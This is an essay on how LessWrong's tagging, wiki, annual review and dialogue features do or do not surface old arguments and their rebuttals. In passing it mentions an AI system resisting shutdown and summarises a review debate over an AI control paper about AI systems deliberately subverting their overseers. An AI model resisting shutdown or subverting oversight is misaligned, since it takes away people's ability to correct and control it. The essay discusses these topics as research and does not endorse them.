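LessWrong introduced tags in a hurry in March 2020, when half of all new posts were about Covid-19 and readers needed a way to filter them. It started with one tag, added more in April, and let ordinary users create them in July. Any user can attach an existing tag to any post, including somebody else's. The LessWrong team reviews every new tag and has the final say on what it means and which posts belong under it.

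### How votes order a tag page

Attaching a tag to a post counts as a vote that the tag is relevant. Other users can vote its relevance up or down with ordinary or strong votes, which carry the same weights as karma votes. A post keeps the tag while its relevance votes add up to more than zero, and by default the tag page lists the posts with the highest totals first.

The developers didn't sort tag pages by karma alone, because that can put popular posts above more relevant ones. In *Tag Relevance Systems (Feedback Requested)* (2020), Raemon of the LessWrong team gave the example of "Meditations on Moloch", a well-known essay by Scott Alexander. Somebody might reasonably tag it "economics", since it touches on economic ideas, and sorting by karma would then probably place it above posts that are actually about economics.

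Here is an invented example with numbers, for a tag called "AI shutdown":

| Post | Karma | Relevance votes | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A famous essay on industrial accidents, with one paragraph about AI off-switches | 400 | +2, −1 | 1 |
| A short post on why an AI system might resist shutdown | 30 | +2, +2, +6 | 10 |

The short post comes first when the page is sorted by relevance. If it were sorted by karma, a reader interested in shutdown would first see the accident essay, which has one useful paragraph on the subject. One more ordinary downvote on the essay's relevance would bring its relevance total to zero or less and remove it from the page.

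A post's relevance to a topic doesn't depend on whether its argument is right. Ruth's post is entirely about approval training, so it belongs near the top of a page on that subject even though she no longer accepts its argument.

The system also needs people to vote on how relevant posts are to a tag. A commenter in 2020 pointed out that one person can create a tag, describe it and find the posts that fit, but a decent ordering takes votes from several people. On LessWrong's *Wiki/Tagging*, a tag page about the tagging system itself, a note about the privacy of tagging with 31 karma is listed fourth, while the post with the most karma, 93, is nineteenth. That post announced major new features for the wiki, so it is at least as central to the subject as the privacy note. It probably ranks low because few people voted on its relevance.

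In 2020 the team considered a multiple-choice vote instead, with options such as "top" and "high", so that one careful person could order a whole page. Multicore, a prolific tagger, noticed that if the order depended only on the median vote, a troll could add the tag to a batch of unrelated posts, rate them all "top", and, as their only voter, send them to the top of the page. Under the existing system, posts that many people have endorsed are harder to displace.

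### The campaign to tag the archive

On 28 July 2020 the LessWrong team asked for volunteers to tag more than ten years of posts. *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread*, by team member Ruby, explains why. Ruby thinks of intellectual progress as a "sustained conversation" in which later thinkers build on earlier ones, as the Royal Society's meetings and journal allowed them to do. LessWrong made it easy to discuss the current week's posts but hard to continue an older discussion. The site had 81 posts on anthropics, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist, but none from the previous four months, so a newcomer interested in the subject would have found nothing about it on the homepage.

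A progress bar on the homepage showed how many posts with at least 25 karma had at least one tag. At one point there were 4,735 posts to get through. Volunteers arranged a video call to finish the last of them, and on 22 August, less than four weeks after the appeal, the team announced that the bar had reached 100%. By then users had applied about 15,400 tags to some 8,000 posts, including many below the karma threshold.

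The measure was generous because it counted any tag. LessWrong has six very broad "core tags", including AI and Rationality, and one of the organisers admitted it was relatively easy to give every post at least one of them. But a post tagged only "AI" is hardly easier to find than an untagged one.

The threshold also worked against old posts. Every upvote on the earlier site was worth only one point, so an early post may have less karma than an equally popular modern one. The same organiser considered raising the threshold to 40, so that volunteers wouldn't have to tag mediocre recent posts, and giving strong upvotes to older posts that deserved to clear it. But the threshold stayed at 25, partly because it seemed unfair to change the target after people had started work.

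After the campaign, a user suggested adding a second progress bar for posts with at least 30 or 50 comments, since some of the busiest old discussions were under posts that had never reached 25 karma. That might have worked better for finding old arguments. Someone replied that several posts were more worth tagging for their comments than for the posts themselves.

### Only posts carry tags

The announcement of the full progress bar promised commenters, as well as authors, that their work would not disappear from view after a week or two. Tags can do much less for commenters. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist and longtime LessWrong user, wrote in a 2024 discussion of the site's wiki that "there is no way to 'tag' a comment right now." *What's a Wikitag?* (Ruby, 2025) also describes tags as labels for posts. A user had asked for tags on Shortform entries as early as 2020, and LessWrong may have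 extended the system since Gwern wrote. But in the system that Gwern and Ruby describe, users can tag only a whole post, not a single argument inside it.

Tagging would make Ruth's claim easier to find, but not Owen's objection. Readers could give her post an "approval training" tag and vote it to the top of the tag's page, but his objection would not appear there. A reader would have to open her post and find his comment three replies down.

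Ruth's concession is even harder to find through tags. It sits under a post on computing budgets, which shouldn't have the tag either, because the team advises against tagging posts that barely touch on a subject. The EA Forum's broader rule asks contributors to consider a post's comments when they choose its tags, and to apply a tag if the subject is the main focus of at least a paragraph or about five sentences. Under that rule, forty comments between Ruth and Owen could justify tagging a post, but Ruth's passing remark would still be too short.

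Owen could rewrite his objection as a post and tag it. The tag page would then list his post and Ruth's, perhaps several places apart, with nothing to show that one answers the other. He would struggle to justify a separate tag for the dispute, because it has only two posts and the team suggests that a tag should have at least three good ones, preferably by two or more authors.

Gwern suggested using links to get around the limit. Commenters who mention a concept would link to its wiki page, which would automatically list their comments so that anyone could find them again. If Owen had linked to a page on approval training, and Ruth had done the same when she conceded, the page would list both comments. Gwern expected people to use these implicit tags far more than the existing kind, because adding a link is part of writing the comment. But Ruth would still have to remember to add a link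 to a passing remark.

An editor can also link to a comment by hand in the text at the top of a tag page. A team member suggested doing this for notable comments when a user asked in 2020 about tagging an important one. That text became more important after LessWrong combined its tags with its wiki.

### A list of posts and a written page

LessWrong's older wiki still received about 2,000 page views a day in 2020. That September the team began moving 573 of the wiki's pages, totaling 266,000 words, to the main site. *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki* lists 111 pages that covered the same concepts as existing tags, including AI Boxing (Containment), AI Takeoff and AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. The software joined the edit histories of each pair, but volunteers had to combine the texts. Until they did, visitors saw only the tag's text and had to open the page's history to read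 the older article. One user complained that the site had in effect hidden the more detailed material. In November, *Latest and Greatest Wiki-Tag Updates* (2020) announced that the import was complete after dozens of hours of cleanup.

LessWrong calls the result a wikitag. In Ruby's example, the page for functional decision theory can have an article explaining the theory, with a list of posts about it below. Editors can use a checkbox to turn off a page's tag features, which removes the list and prevents users from attaching the page to posts. Ruby suggests this for pages such as "Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI", which is more like a post with shared ownership than a topic.

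Without a written account of the dispute, a page on approval training might only list Ruth's post with 150 karma, another on the cost of human feedback, and a third on how approval training works in practice. Readers could use the list to choose what to open, but they couldn't tell from it which posts disagree.

An editor could add three sentences above the list. The first would state Ruth's argument and link to her post. The second would summarise Owen's objection and link to his comment. The third would report that Ruth later accepted the objection, and link to her remark under the post on computing budgets. Links can point to any comment, so it wouldn't matter how deep in a thread Owen objected or where Ruth conceded. Readers wouldn't have to reconstruct the dispute from forty comments.

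Only someone who had already come across both threads could write those sentences, and that person would no longer need the page. In its guidelines for tag descriptions, the team recommends a clear definition, other words that people might search for, links to related tags and perhaps a list of good introductions. It doesn't ask editors to describe the main objections or say who has answered them.

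Links between related pages have depended on people noticing that they were missing. In April 2020 a user went to tag "That Alien Message", an early essay by Yudkowsky, with "AI Alignment". The essay was already tagged "AI Boxing", but it wasn't listed on the AI Alignment page, and the AI Boxing page didn't link to the AI Alignment page. The user was told that the essay should have both tags and that related pages should link to each other. But the team was reluctant to make one tag automatically include another, because a narrower subject doesn't always fall entirely within a broader one.

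Changes in vocabulary can also divide a debate. People on LessWrong once wrote about "optimisation daemons" and later about "inner alignment", and both terms concern the danger that a trained system will develop goals its designers didn't intend. While planning the tags, one developer worried that tags would make outdated terms permanent. The developer decided that a new page could explain the change and link to the old one, but that someone who understood both sets of posts would have to write it. Until someone does, a claim under the old name and a reply under the new one may be on separate, unlinked pages.

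Readers can check when a page's text last changed, which was 7 February 2025 for *What's a Wikitag?* and 15 February 2025 for *Wiki/Tagging*. However, a copy of *Wiki/Tagging* with that date lists no post later than August 2023. The last edit may only have corrected a typo or changed a name, so even a recent date is weak evidence that anybody has checked the page for new arguments.

### What came over from Arbital

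In February 2025 LessWrong imported the public content of Arbital, a website that was meant to become a successor to Wikipedia. Arbital's developers had abandoned the project in 2017, and by the end it was slow to load and wouldn't let people log in. It still held a large amount of writing on mathematics and alignment, including roughly a quarter of a million words by Yudkowsky. The LessWrong team worked with MIRI to move the material, and also recreated several of Arbital's features:

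| Feature | What it does |
|---|---|
| Lens | Adds a tab to a wiki page with another version or view of the same subject |
| Summary | Gives the preview that appears when a reader points at a link to the page; editors can write several |
| Redlink | Marks, in red, a link to a page that nobody has written yet |
| Claim | Embeds a statement on which readers can record a prediction |
| Inline reaction | Lets a reader attach a reaction to a particular passage |

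Lenses are the most useful of these for a disputed argument. Wiki editors often revert changes that express a minority view. One LessWrong user reported that this had happened to some opinions about decision theory they had added to a main page, though they found the decision understandable. With a lens, a critic can write a separate version without changing the existing text. Readers can "like" either version, and the site lists lenses with more likes first. Owen could write a lens on what is wrong with approval training, and it would appear as a tab on the same page as Ruth's view.

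Gwern had argued the year before that this kind of wiki usually fails. People tired of Wikipedia's need for consensus keep building sites where everyone can have their own version of an article, and Gwern knew of none that had really succeeded. There are too few editors for so many versions, so most are thin and their authors soon abandon them. Gwern gave Arbital as an example. LessWrong has an advantage over a new wiki because it began with a large stock of finished writing and an active forum. But the import didn't bring Arbital's editors, and most of Owen's potential readers may never open a second tab.

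Readers have had trouble objecting to the imported pages. One wanted to dispute part of an alignment article titled "Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals". When they clicked the comment button, the article vanished and a prompt invited them to discuss changes to the page. LessWrong replied that it deliberately makes comments on wiki pages less prominent because many of them go out of date, but agreed that the prompt was too narrow. Editing the article is also difficult, because the team sets a higher bar for changes to good Arbital pages, especially those written in one author's voice. This protects Yudkowsky's explanations from clumsy edits, but objections to them will often have to go in a comment or a lens.

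Claims come closest to labelling a single argument. The blogger Hoffman, in *Improve comments by tagging claims*, had welcomed them on Arbital as a way to reduce nitpicking. Commenters often attack minor facts, he wrote, because many have no theory of their own to compare with the author's and find a small detail easier to accept or reject. If the author marked the important claims, readers might respond to those instead. On LessWrong, Ruth could embed the claim that approval training leaves an AI system with no long-term goal. A wide spread of predictions would show that people disagree, but readers would have to look elsewhere for the reasons.

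### Who looks after the pages?

The early taggers got little credit for their work. During the 2020 campaign, Ruby regretted that there was still no way to recognise them and asked for ideas. Users suggested karma, badges, a post of thanks and a book of the year's best tags. The team did give the most active contributors a five-book set of some of the site's best posts, but someone who corrected a wiki page the following year could not expect the same reward.

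The team also tried to make the work easier. In September 2020 it launched a dashboard for the people who maintained the pages, and *Latest and Greatest Wiki-Tag Updates* announced major upgrades to it that November. Any user could flag a page that needed work, and editors could go through the flagged pages one by one. A feed showed recent edits and discussions.

In June 2021 LessWrong began to let users vote on individual edits, and the votes added to the editor's karma. Each page listed its contributors, and readers could point at a name to see which parts of the text that person wrote. One user went back through two months of edits to reward the editors, and another found that they could upvote an edit from twelve years earlier.

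By the time of the Arbital import, the team had dropped votes on edits. It had wanted them to encourage good contributions, but said that this "didn't quite work out". Votes on separate edits also would not have told readers whether the page as a whole was any good. The team replaced them with likes, which count for as much as the user's strong vote and help decide a page's place in the main list of concepts. Other people can see who gave a like, but it doesn't add to anybody's karma. Readers now have a better guide to quality, though editors get less reward for improving a page that other people wrote.

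Oliver Habryka had been thinking about a more personal kind of wiki. In the 2024 discussion with Gwern, he observed that Gwern's essays remain useful as references because Gwern keeps updating them, while LessWrong posts are usually tied to the time they were published. LessWrong had never really let users make their own wiki pages, he wrote, mainly because readers would have had nowhere to find them. The site could list the pages on user profiles, but he doubted that this would bring them enough attention.

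Gwern thought motivation was also a problem, since writing an anonymous account of the consensus isn't very rewarding. He proposed giving each concept one shared article, with signed entries below it that only their authors could edit. The alignment researcher TurnTrout, for example, could use an entry called "Reward is not the optimization target" as a guide to all his posts and comments on that argument, and add related posts by other people. Someone in the discussion replied that wikis about video games do well because the game determines which subjects need a page, but people who work on an unsettled subject may divide it up in incompatible ways.

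Since the Arbital import, any user has been able to create a wiki page that isn't a tag, and Ruby mentions personal wiki pages as one use. These pages still face the problem Habryka described. Likes determine the order of the main list, and soon after it launched, a team member said that much of the scoring came from two people who had gone through the pages. If Ruth wrote a page explaining why she had changed her mind, it would start near the bottom of the list.

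## Does the annual review bring back arguments and their rebuttals?

Every winter LessWrong asks its users to review posts from an earlier year and decide which were worth keeping. The posts are between one and two years old by then, so authors and readers have had time to change their minds. They can say so in a review beneath the original post. Ruth, for example, could write a review saying that she no longer believes her argument about approval training. LessWrong calls this "kind of like our site's peer review", though it happens long after publication.

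### The first review

Raemon opened the first review in November 2019 with *The LessWrong 2018 Review*. He quoted Habryka's observation that physicists publish new ideas in journals and later put the important, true ones into textbooks, where the next generation learns them. LessWrong had no equivalent of textbooks. Its highest reward was curation, and Raemon admitted that the bar for curation wasn't very high.

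Raemon wanted the review to reward authors over the long term and to produce a "Best of 2018", both online and as a printed book. He also wanted to find out what the community believed about controversial posts. Upvotes don't show this, since people upvote some posts because they agree with them and others because they find the hypotheses exciting, and comments show only what a vocal minority thinks. He therefore planned a vote on which posts seemed useful in retrospect and which seemed "epistemically sound", or well reasoned and supported. The organisers also distrusted upvotes and comments as rewards for authors. According to *Voting Phase of 2018 LW Review*, LessWrong depends, like much of the internet, on "people who are slightly bored at work", who tend to upvote exciting posts and comment on controversial ones.

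For about ten days, users with at least 1,000 karma nominated posts and explained how they had found them useful. Seventy-five posts received two or more nominations. Users originally had until the end of December to review these posts, but the team extended the deadline by two weeks because it decided it had been silly to expect much work over the holidays. *The Review Phase* asked for personal accounts of a post's influence, essays that placed it in a wider debate, and checks of particular claims. Authors could also review their own work, and one of the suggested verdicts was "I actually changed my mind and think this is useful but wrong".

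*2018 Review* reported that only 59 of the 430 eligible users voted. Thirty-nine people wrote 120 reviews. The team had offered $2,000 for the best few posts and up to $2,000 for the best reviews. The team began taking orders for the book in December 2020, when even the newest posts from 2018 were almost two years old.

### The present procedure

The latest completed review covered posts from 2024. RobertM of the LessWrong team launched it on 1 December 2025 with *Are we full of bullshit?* He described himself as one of the team's more sceptical members about the review, but still thought it worth people's time because most questions on LessWrong can't be settled by a proof or a clean experiment. Even when machine learning experiments can be replicated, he wrote, it isn't clear how much people can learn from the results about whether AI will kill everyone. Users therefore need another way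 to check whether the posts that excited them still make sense.

| Phase | Usual length | What users do | What a post needs to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary voting | 2 weeks | Vote for posts they consider important | Two positive votes |
| Discussion | 4 weeks | Write reviews, a special kind of comment | One review |
| Final voting | 2 weeks | Vote again | A place in roughly the top 50 |

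The team replaced the written nominations of 2019 with preliminary votes because the number of posts had more than doubled and it wanted reviewers to concentrate on posts that had a chance of doing well. It has also opened the vote to far more people. In the review of 2023 posts, anyone with an account created before 2023 could vote, and everyone else could still write reviews.

The organisers ask for reviews that give voters new information. A review that describes a specific misunderstanding the post caused is more useful than one that just calls the post "great" or "overrated". During final voting, the software makes people at least skim the reviews before they settle on a vote. If Owen reviewed Ruth's post, a voter who remembered it fondly would have to glance at his objection. None of the features in the earlier sections shows a post's admirers a rebuttal in this way.

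### What a vote costs and how much it counts

LessWrong uses quadratic voting, a system in which each extra unit of strength costs more than the one before. The first unit costs one point, the second costs two, the third costs three, and so on. A vote of strength n therefore costs n(n + 1)/2 points. The ballot simplifies this to three strengths:

| Strength | Meaning | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 1 point |
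| 4 | Important | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 points |
| 9 | Extremely important | 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 points |

Each voter has 500 points. A vote of 9 uses 45 points, a 4 uses 10 and a 1 uses 1, so someone who gave five posts a 9, twenty a 4 and seventy-five a 1 would use all 500. If a voter uses more than 500, the software reduces all of their votes in proportion. People can also vote against a post.

Each increase in a vote's strength uses more points than the last, so voters can mark a few favourites but need many points to push them hard. A voter who uses only 9s can support eleven posts, with a total strength of 99. The same 500 points are enough for fifty 4s, with a total strength of 200. One user thought 500 points was far too many, because only very active readers know enough posts to use them all, which gives those readers more influence. That user expected to raise some votes from 1 to 4,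 or from 4 to 9, just to use up the points.

The site then multiplies each vote by the voter's strong-vote power. Earlier reviews gave triple weight to everyone with at least 1,000 karma and ordinary weight to everyone else. In *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, published in February 2025, Raemon explained that he had never liked this "arbitrary cliff". It gave people who had just reached 1,000 karma more power than he wanted them to have, and gave too little to those who had shown good judgement for much longer. The site's ordinary scale of strong votes gives these weights:

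| Voter's karma | Old weight | New weight | What a vote of 4 is now worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| 25,000 | 3 | 10 | 40 |

Vote weight now rises more smoothly with karma, but the site's veterans have a larger advantage over newcomers. A user with 1,000 karma has twice the weight of a user with 100, down from three times, while a user with 25,000 karma has ten times the weight of a newcomer, up from three times. An outsider who sees a flaw that the regulars have missed will do better to write a review than to rely on a vote. The published results show votes before weighting, because the weighted figures might reveal who cast them.

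### How many posts get through

Users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024, and the review reduced them to 50. The two previous rounds were about as selective:

| | 2022 posts | 2023 posts | 2024 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 5,330 | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 579 (10.9%) | 662 (10.6%) | 671 (13.9%) |
| Reviewed, with a positive vote total | 161 (3.0%) | 209 (3.3%) | 196 (4.1%) |
| Selected for display | 50 (0.9%) | 50 (0.8%) | 50 (1.0%) |
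| Voters | 333 | 408 | 363 |

The shares went up in the latest round mainly because people had written fewer posts. Participation fell slightly, with 94 people writing reviews, down from 100 the year before. The team asks everyone to vote on at least six posts, but only 135 of the 363 voters did so, compared with 161 of 408 the year before.

The shortage of reviewers probably matters more for buried arguments than the shortage of voters. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports that 363 posts got enough preliminary votes to enter the discussion phase, but only 168 received a review and went on to the final vote. More than half were dropped because nobody reviewed them. Ruth's post, with its 150 karma, might easily collect two preliminary votes and then be dropped for lack of a review.

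Prizes may have helped a little. The team gave prizes of $50 to $200 to 31 of the 227 reviews in that round, and had separately paid two users to write reviews. But between the review of 2018 posts and the review of 2024 posts, the number of posts to cover grew by a factor of about 2.8, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of about 2.4, from 39 to 94.

Experienced users also cast most of the votes. In the 2022 round, the 121 voters with at least 1,000 karma cast 56% of the votes, even before the site weighted them.

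As of early October 2026, LessWrong does not appear to have opened its review of 2025 posts. Each of the last six reviews began in the first five days of December, so this doesn't suggest that LessWrong has dropped the review.

### When the author has changed his mind

A review of a 2023 post about interpretability comes close to what a reader of Ruth's post would need. Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by examining its inner workings. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argued that hardly any of the reasons people gave for expecting this work to make AI safer were convincing. When the post came up for review, he went through it claim by claim and estimated how likely each was to be right:

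| Claim in the 2023 post | His later verdict |
|---|---|
| Interpretability is a poor way to predict what future systems will do | Correct, with more than 90% confidence |
| Using interpretability to check AI systems for deception is "out of reach" | Unsure, and the phrase is now a little too strong |
| Successful interpretability could do harm by making AI more capable | Probably wrong |
| The world is too uncoordinated for researchers to publish interpretability work safely | Wrong |

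He had become more optimistic mainly because of sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features that people can often interpret. He had known people who tried the general idea without success, and he was surprised by how well it later worked. He still saw serious limits, since the features captured only about 65% of the variation in the activity, so a model rebuilt from them would perform very badly. He stood by the post's view of what the field should prioritise and still wanted everyone working on interpretability to read the post.

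This tells later readers much more than a retraction would, because they can see which parts of the argument the author has given up, which he still defends and what evidence changed his mind. The post finished 26th, and the copy on the Alignment Forum carries a "Best of LessWrong 2023" label. The first comment on that copy is an objection from Richard Ngo, who wrote that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. The author's later surprise about sparse autoencoders seems to give Ngo's objection modest support.

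Other authors have gone further and revised the post itself. In December 2020, during the review of 2019 posts, TurnTrout announced a rewrite of his post on why AI systems with many different goals would tend to seek power. Raemon had hoped from the start that authors would revise their posts, and thought a printed book would give them an extra reason to do so. But if Ruth never returns to her post, someone else will have to write the review.

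### When a critic writes the review

"AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion", which won the 2023 round, is about keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it is trying to defeat its overseers' precautions. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, criticized it in a review that linked to his longer post, "The Case Against AI Control Research". He argued that deliberate subversion by the first very powerful AI systems accounts for only a small part of the danger. He saw the main problem as getting those early systems to work out how to align much more intelligent ones before anyone builds them. That problem is hard to hand over to an AI because people would find it hard to tell whether its answer was right.

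Raemon didn't fully agree, but he wrote that this had changed his view of the world more directly than anything else in that year's reviews. One of the paper's authors also reviewed it, and defended it by pointing out that AI companies and other researchers had built on it. That influence doesn't settle the dispute, since a paper can inspire a lot of research that does little to reduce the risk Wentworth is worried about. It is unclear whether any of the authors answered Wentworth directly.

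Readers of the winning post can at least find the objection. Whenever LessWrong spotlights the post, a critical review with 10 or more karma appears alongside it, and the site's page of winners highlights Wentworth's review. In a comment under *Are we full of bullshit?*, one of the organisers recommended putting the most important disagreement in the first sentence, since skimmers see only one line. Owen could make his point about planning ahead in that line, without writing a whole post.

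Agreement votes don't count towards the 10-karma threshold, so a review can qualify even if most readers disagree with it. After the 2024 round, RobertM thanked Zack Davis for being the most disagreed-with reviewer and said that at least one of Davis's reviews had influenced his own vote.

A post can keep its place in the results despite criticism. One reviewer voted at full strength against a 2023 post about vegan advocacy in the effective altruism movement because it seemed to misrepresent the people it quoted, and asked its supporters whether they had checked the sources. The post still finished 23rd. Voters may have disagreed with the complaint, or they may have thought the post was valuable anyway. We can't tell which from the votes, because the ballot has a single scale for importance. Raemon had originally planned a separate vote on whether a post is sound.

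### From printed books to a page of winners

The team published books of the best posts from 2018, 2019 and 2020. The third, *The Carving of Reality*, came out in August 2023, more than two and a half years after its newest post was written. The books took a long time to make, needed constant work on shipping and sales, and reached only a small fraction of the people who read the posts online.

In February 2024 the team turned to the website instead. *New LessWrong review winner UI* introduced a page called "The LeastWrong", with the top 50 posts from every review so far, sorted into six sections: Rationality, Optimization, World, Practical, AI Strategy and Technical AI Safety. Each post has its own artwork, and logged-in users see the posts they haven't read in darker colours.

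Some users disliked the page's earlier name because it suggested that these were the site's most accurate posts. One pointed out that voters also reward originality, depth and importance, and often admire posts that are "big if true". The page now has a plainer name, Best of LessWrong. This describes it better, but newcomers may still assume the community has endorsed everything on it.

Readers also complained that they had to hover over a title to see its author, that there were no summaries, and that a browser search could match a post inside a collapsed section without showing it. When someone suggested displaying reviews as a guide, a team member doubted that they would help people choose what to read, thinking that most were either generic praise or too detailed for anyone who hadn't read the post. A year later the team had added reviews to the page anyway, and to the spotlights at the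 top of the homepage. The detailed reviews are the useful ones for someone who already knows the claim and wants to see the best objection.

### Do claims and replies both reach the top 50?

Many of the fullest rebuttals on LessWrong are posts in their own right, and these have to compete for a place like any other post. The published rankings include several pairs in which one post answers another:

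| Claim | Rank | Reply | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" | 1st (2022) | "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" | 3rd (2022) |
| "The shard theory of human values" | 49th (2022) | "Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem" | 117th (2022) |
| "A central AI alignment problem: capabilities generalization, and the sharp left turn" | 43rd (2022) | "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn" | 127th (2023) |

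The review worked best for the first pair. Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster and Paul Christiano's point-by-point response both finished in the top three, so a newcomer browsing the winners can find them together. In the other pairs, the claim reached the top 50 but the reply didn't. There are too few examples to conclude that voters are biased towards claims, and those replies may have been weaker posts. But replies are at a disadvantage when people vote on importance, because a reply usually matters only to people who care about the post it answers.

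In the third pair, the reply came out in a later year than the original, so voters considered it twelve months later, in a different contest. Raemon suggested in 2019 that future reviews might reconsider earlier winners if there had been something like a "replication crisis", in which researchers discover that many accepted findings don't hold up. The regular procedure still covers one year's posts at a time.

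Comments can't win a place in the review, but a post made from a comment can. One 2022 post with a title beginning "Comment reply" finished 28th. However, few people will turn a comment into a post when they have half forgotten the exchange. Users can enter articles from outside LessWrong more easily, by submitting links on the nomination page.

### The wait, and the incentive to stay silent

Raemon was more confident in the delay than in any other part of the design. He argued that a new post is exciting, and that people can only tell later whether it has become a useful tool for thinking. But a post published in January waits almost two years for its review, and AI can change a lot in that time. Most people who will ever read Ruth's post may do so before anyone is asked to reconsider it.

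In 2024 the team tried to give readers an earlier sign of the review's verdict by opening prediction markets on whether each post with over 100 karma would reach the top 50. A post's karma turned gold if the market price implied a chance above 50%. Ruth's post would have qualified for a market, and Owen could have bet against it. Gold karma might also have given the post extra prestige before he could review it.

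The rules can also discourage critics. A critic who reviews a post that nobody else has reviewed helps it into the final vote, even if the critic wants to keep it out. A user who raised this problem described the alternative as lying "in ambush" until somebody else posts a favourable review, and suggested that reviews marked as critical shouldn't count towards a post's place on the ballot. A commenter who seems to have been an organiser replied that a new review also brings the post back to the homepage, where people who liked it may see it and vote for it, but wasn't sure that this needed fixing. For Owen, the extra attention could be worth the risk, since he wants readers to see the objection and may not mind if the post wins.

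Another user proposed an "anti-review" to find posts that were widely loved but turned out to be false or badly confused. The user argued that people in the existing review look for good posts and don't try very hard to prove anything wrong. Someone answered that readers could find the popular posts that failed to win by comparing the highest-karma posts with the results. People also sometimes nominate a post because they think it is bad and want it re-examined. But about 99% of posts fail to win, and many never receive a review. If Ruth's post were missing from the top 50, readers couldn't tell whether voters had found its flaw or forgotten about it.

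### Will AI posts crowd out everything else?

Some users worry that AI now dominates the vote. One argued that AI posts might take the top places because AI had become the site's main topic, and that this would discourage authors from writing about anything else. The same user found many AI posts too technical to judge. Quadratic voting might make the problem worse, since someone who cares only about AI could give 250 AI posts a vote of +1 and 250 other posts a vote of −1 within the budget of 500 points. People who dislike AI posts could do the reverse.

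An organiser answered that the team would probably continue to separate AI posts from the rest when displaying the winners. If 40 of the top 50 were about AI, the team would very likely make a separate list of the 25 best posts on other subjects. It might look further down the ranking to fill gaps, but probably no lower than about 75th place, because it didn't want to distort the vote.

Judging by their titles, about 30 of the top 50 posts from 2022 were about AI, as were about half of the top 50 from 2023. The alignment debate therefore gets a generous share of the places, but LessWrong's voters in general award them, and their priorities may differ from those of alignment researchers. In the review of 2020 posts, the team also counted Alignment Forum users' votes separately. Those users put a draft report on AI timelines clearly in first place, while voters as a whole chose, by a landslide,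 a post about estimating the risk of catching Covid.

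## What did the 2023 dialogues feature add?

A dialogue is a written conversation that its participants publish as a post, so unlike a comment thread it can enter the annual review. LessWrong opened the format to all its users in autumn 2023. *Announcing Dialogues* describes the new format as a space where a few invited people speak with each other, whereas in a post one person addresses everybody, and in a comment section everybody can talk to everybody.

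The announcement predicted that people would find it easier to explain their views to one particular person than to anyone who might read a post. It also predicted that readers would get nuance they usually hear only by listening in on a conversation. The team had run only about ten dialogues by then, so it had little evidence for either prediction.

If Ruth and Owen had held their forty-comment argument about approval training as a dialogue, it would have had its own page, title and karma, and users could have tagged it, added it to a sequence or nominated it for the review. But they would have had to decide beforehand that the argument was worth having in that format. Owen started with a single objection, and neither of them knew how long the exchange would go on.

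### Writing in a shared document

To start a dialogue in 2023, a user clicked "New Dialogue" in the site's main menu, gave it a title and invited the other participants. The editor works like Google Docs, so everyone can type at once and see what the others are writing before they submit it. Participants can start a reply as soon as they see the other person's point, but the announcement advises letting that person submit first so that nobody is cut off. They can also write over several days, provided they don't leave a partner waiting for more than a day without saying when to expect a reply.

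Participants can tidy the text before publishing it, for example by cutting remarks about stopping for dinner. If one participant tries to change or delete something another wrote, the edit becomes a suggestion that the other can accept or reject. But participants can still cut their own words, so a published dialogue may leave out a bad argument that one side made and then dropped.

The person invited to a dialogue may not reply. *talking at niplav all according to keikaku* was published before niplav, the invited partner, had written anything. A commenter who seems to have been a moderator called it a "weird edge-case" and thought the page should show that niplav hadn't responded. But removing niplav from the list of participants would have prevented niplav from answering, so the commenter left the list unchanged. The person who had published the dialogue was slightly embarrassed and offered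 to take it down. If Owen did the same to Ruth, a reader who skimmed the page might assume that she had seen his objection and had no answer to it.

### Finding a partner and a topic

At first people looked for partners by listing subjects they wanted to discuss in the comments under the announcement. One volunteer asked whether it was right to think of a dangerous AI as a psychopath. Someone on LessWrong had told them a couple of months earlier that Yudkowsky had argued against the analogy, but they couldn't find where, so they offered to have the discussion again with somebody new. Unless the partner knew the original argument and could link to it, the dialogue could only supply new reasons, and Yudkowsky's would remain hard to find.

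The team soon built a page to make the introductions automatically. *New LessWrong feature* explains how this "dialogue matching" worked:

1. A user looked through a list of other users and ticked anyone they might like to have a dialogue with.
2. The other person couldn't see the tick unless they had ticked the user too.
3. When two people had ticked each other, the site sent them a short form asking for possible topics and the format they preferred.
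4. The software created a dialogue for them, with a summary of their answers and suggestions about what to do next.

To help users choose a dialogue partner, the page listed the authors each user had upvoted most over the previous 18 months. For each author, it showed how often the user had agreed or disagreed with them, which subjects the author commented on most, and which of the author's posts the user had read recently. Someone whose comments a user often upvoted but disagreed with would be a promising partner for an argument. Most of the suggested topics came from a poll in which users voted on the disagreements they most wanted to see debated and gave their own opinions.

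The developer who led the work suspected that LessWrong had a "dialogue overhang", meaning that important conversations weren't happening because nobody had found the right people and subjects. The idea came partly from running events. A retreat organiser had once told the developer that the most valuable part is usually the small hallway conversations between talks. Matching was an experiment in doing a good host's job at scale, using the site's voting and reading data instead of personal knowledge of the guests.

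Users' responses suggest that a lack of topics was the harder problem. One wrote that they would probably say yes to almost anyone who had a subject in mind, but they didn't tick the box because they had no subject to propose themselves. A second user was in the same position. Two such people would never match, although either would have accepted an invitation from the other. The first user suggested separate ticks for "interested" and "enthusiastic", with a match only if at least one person was enthusiastic. Another asked why the page began with people. It could have listed topics, let users say publicly which ones interested them, and then shown who else had chosen the same one.

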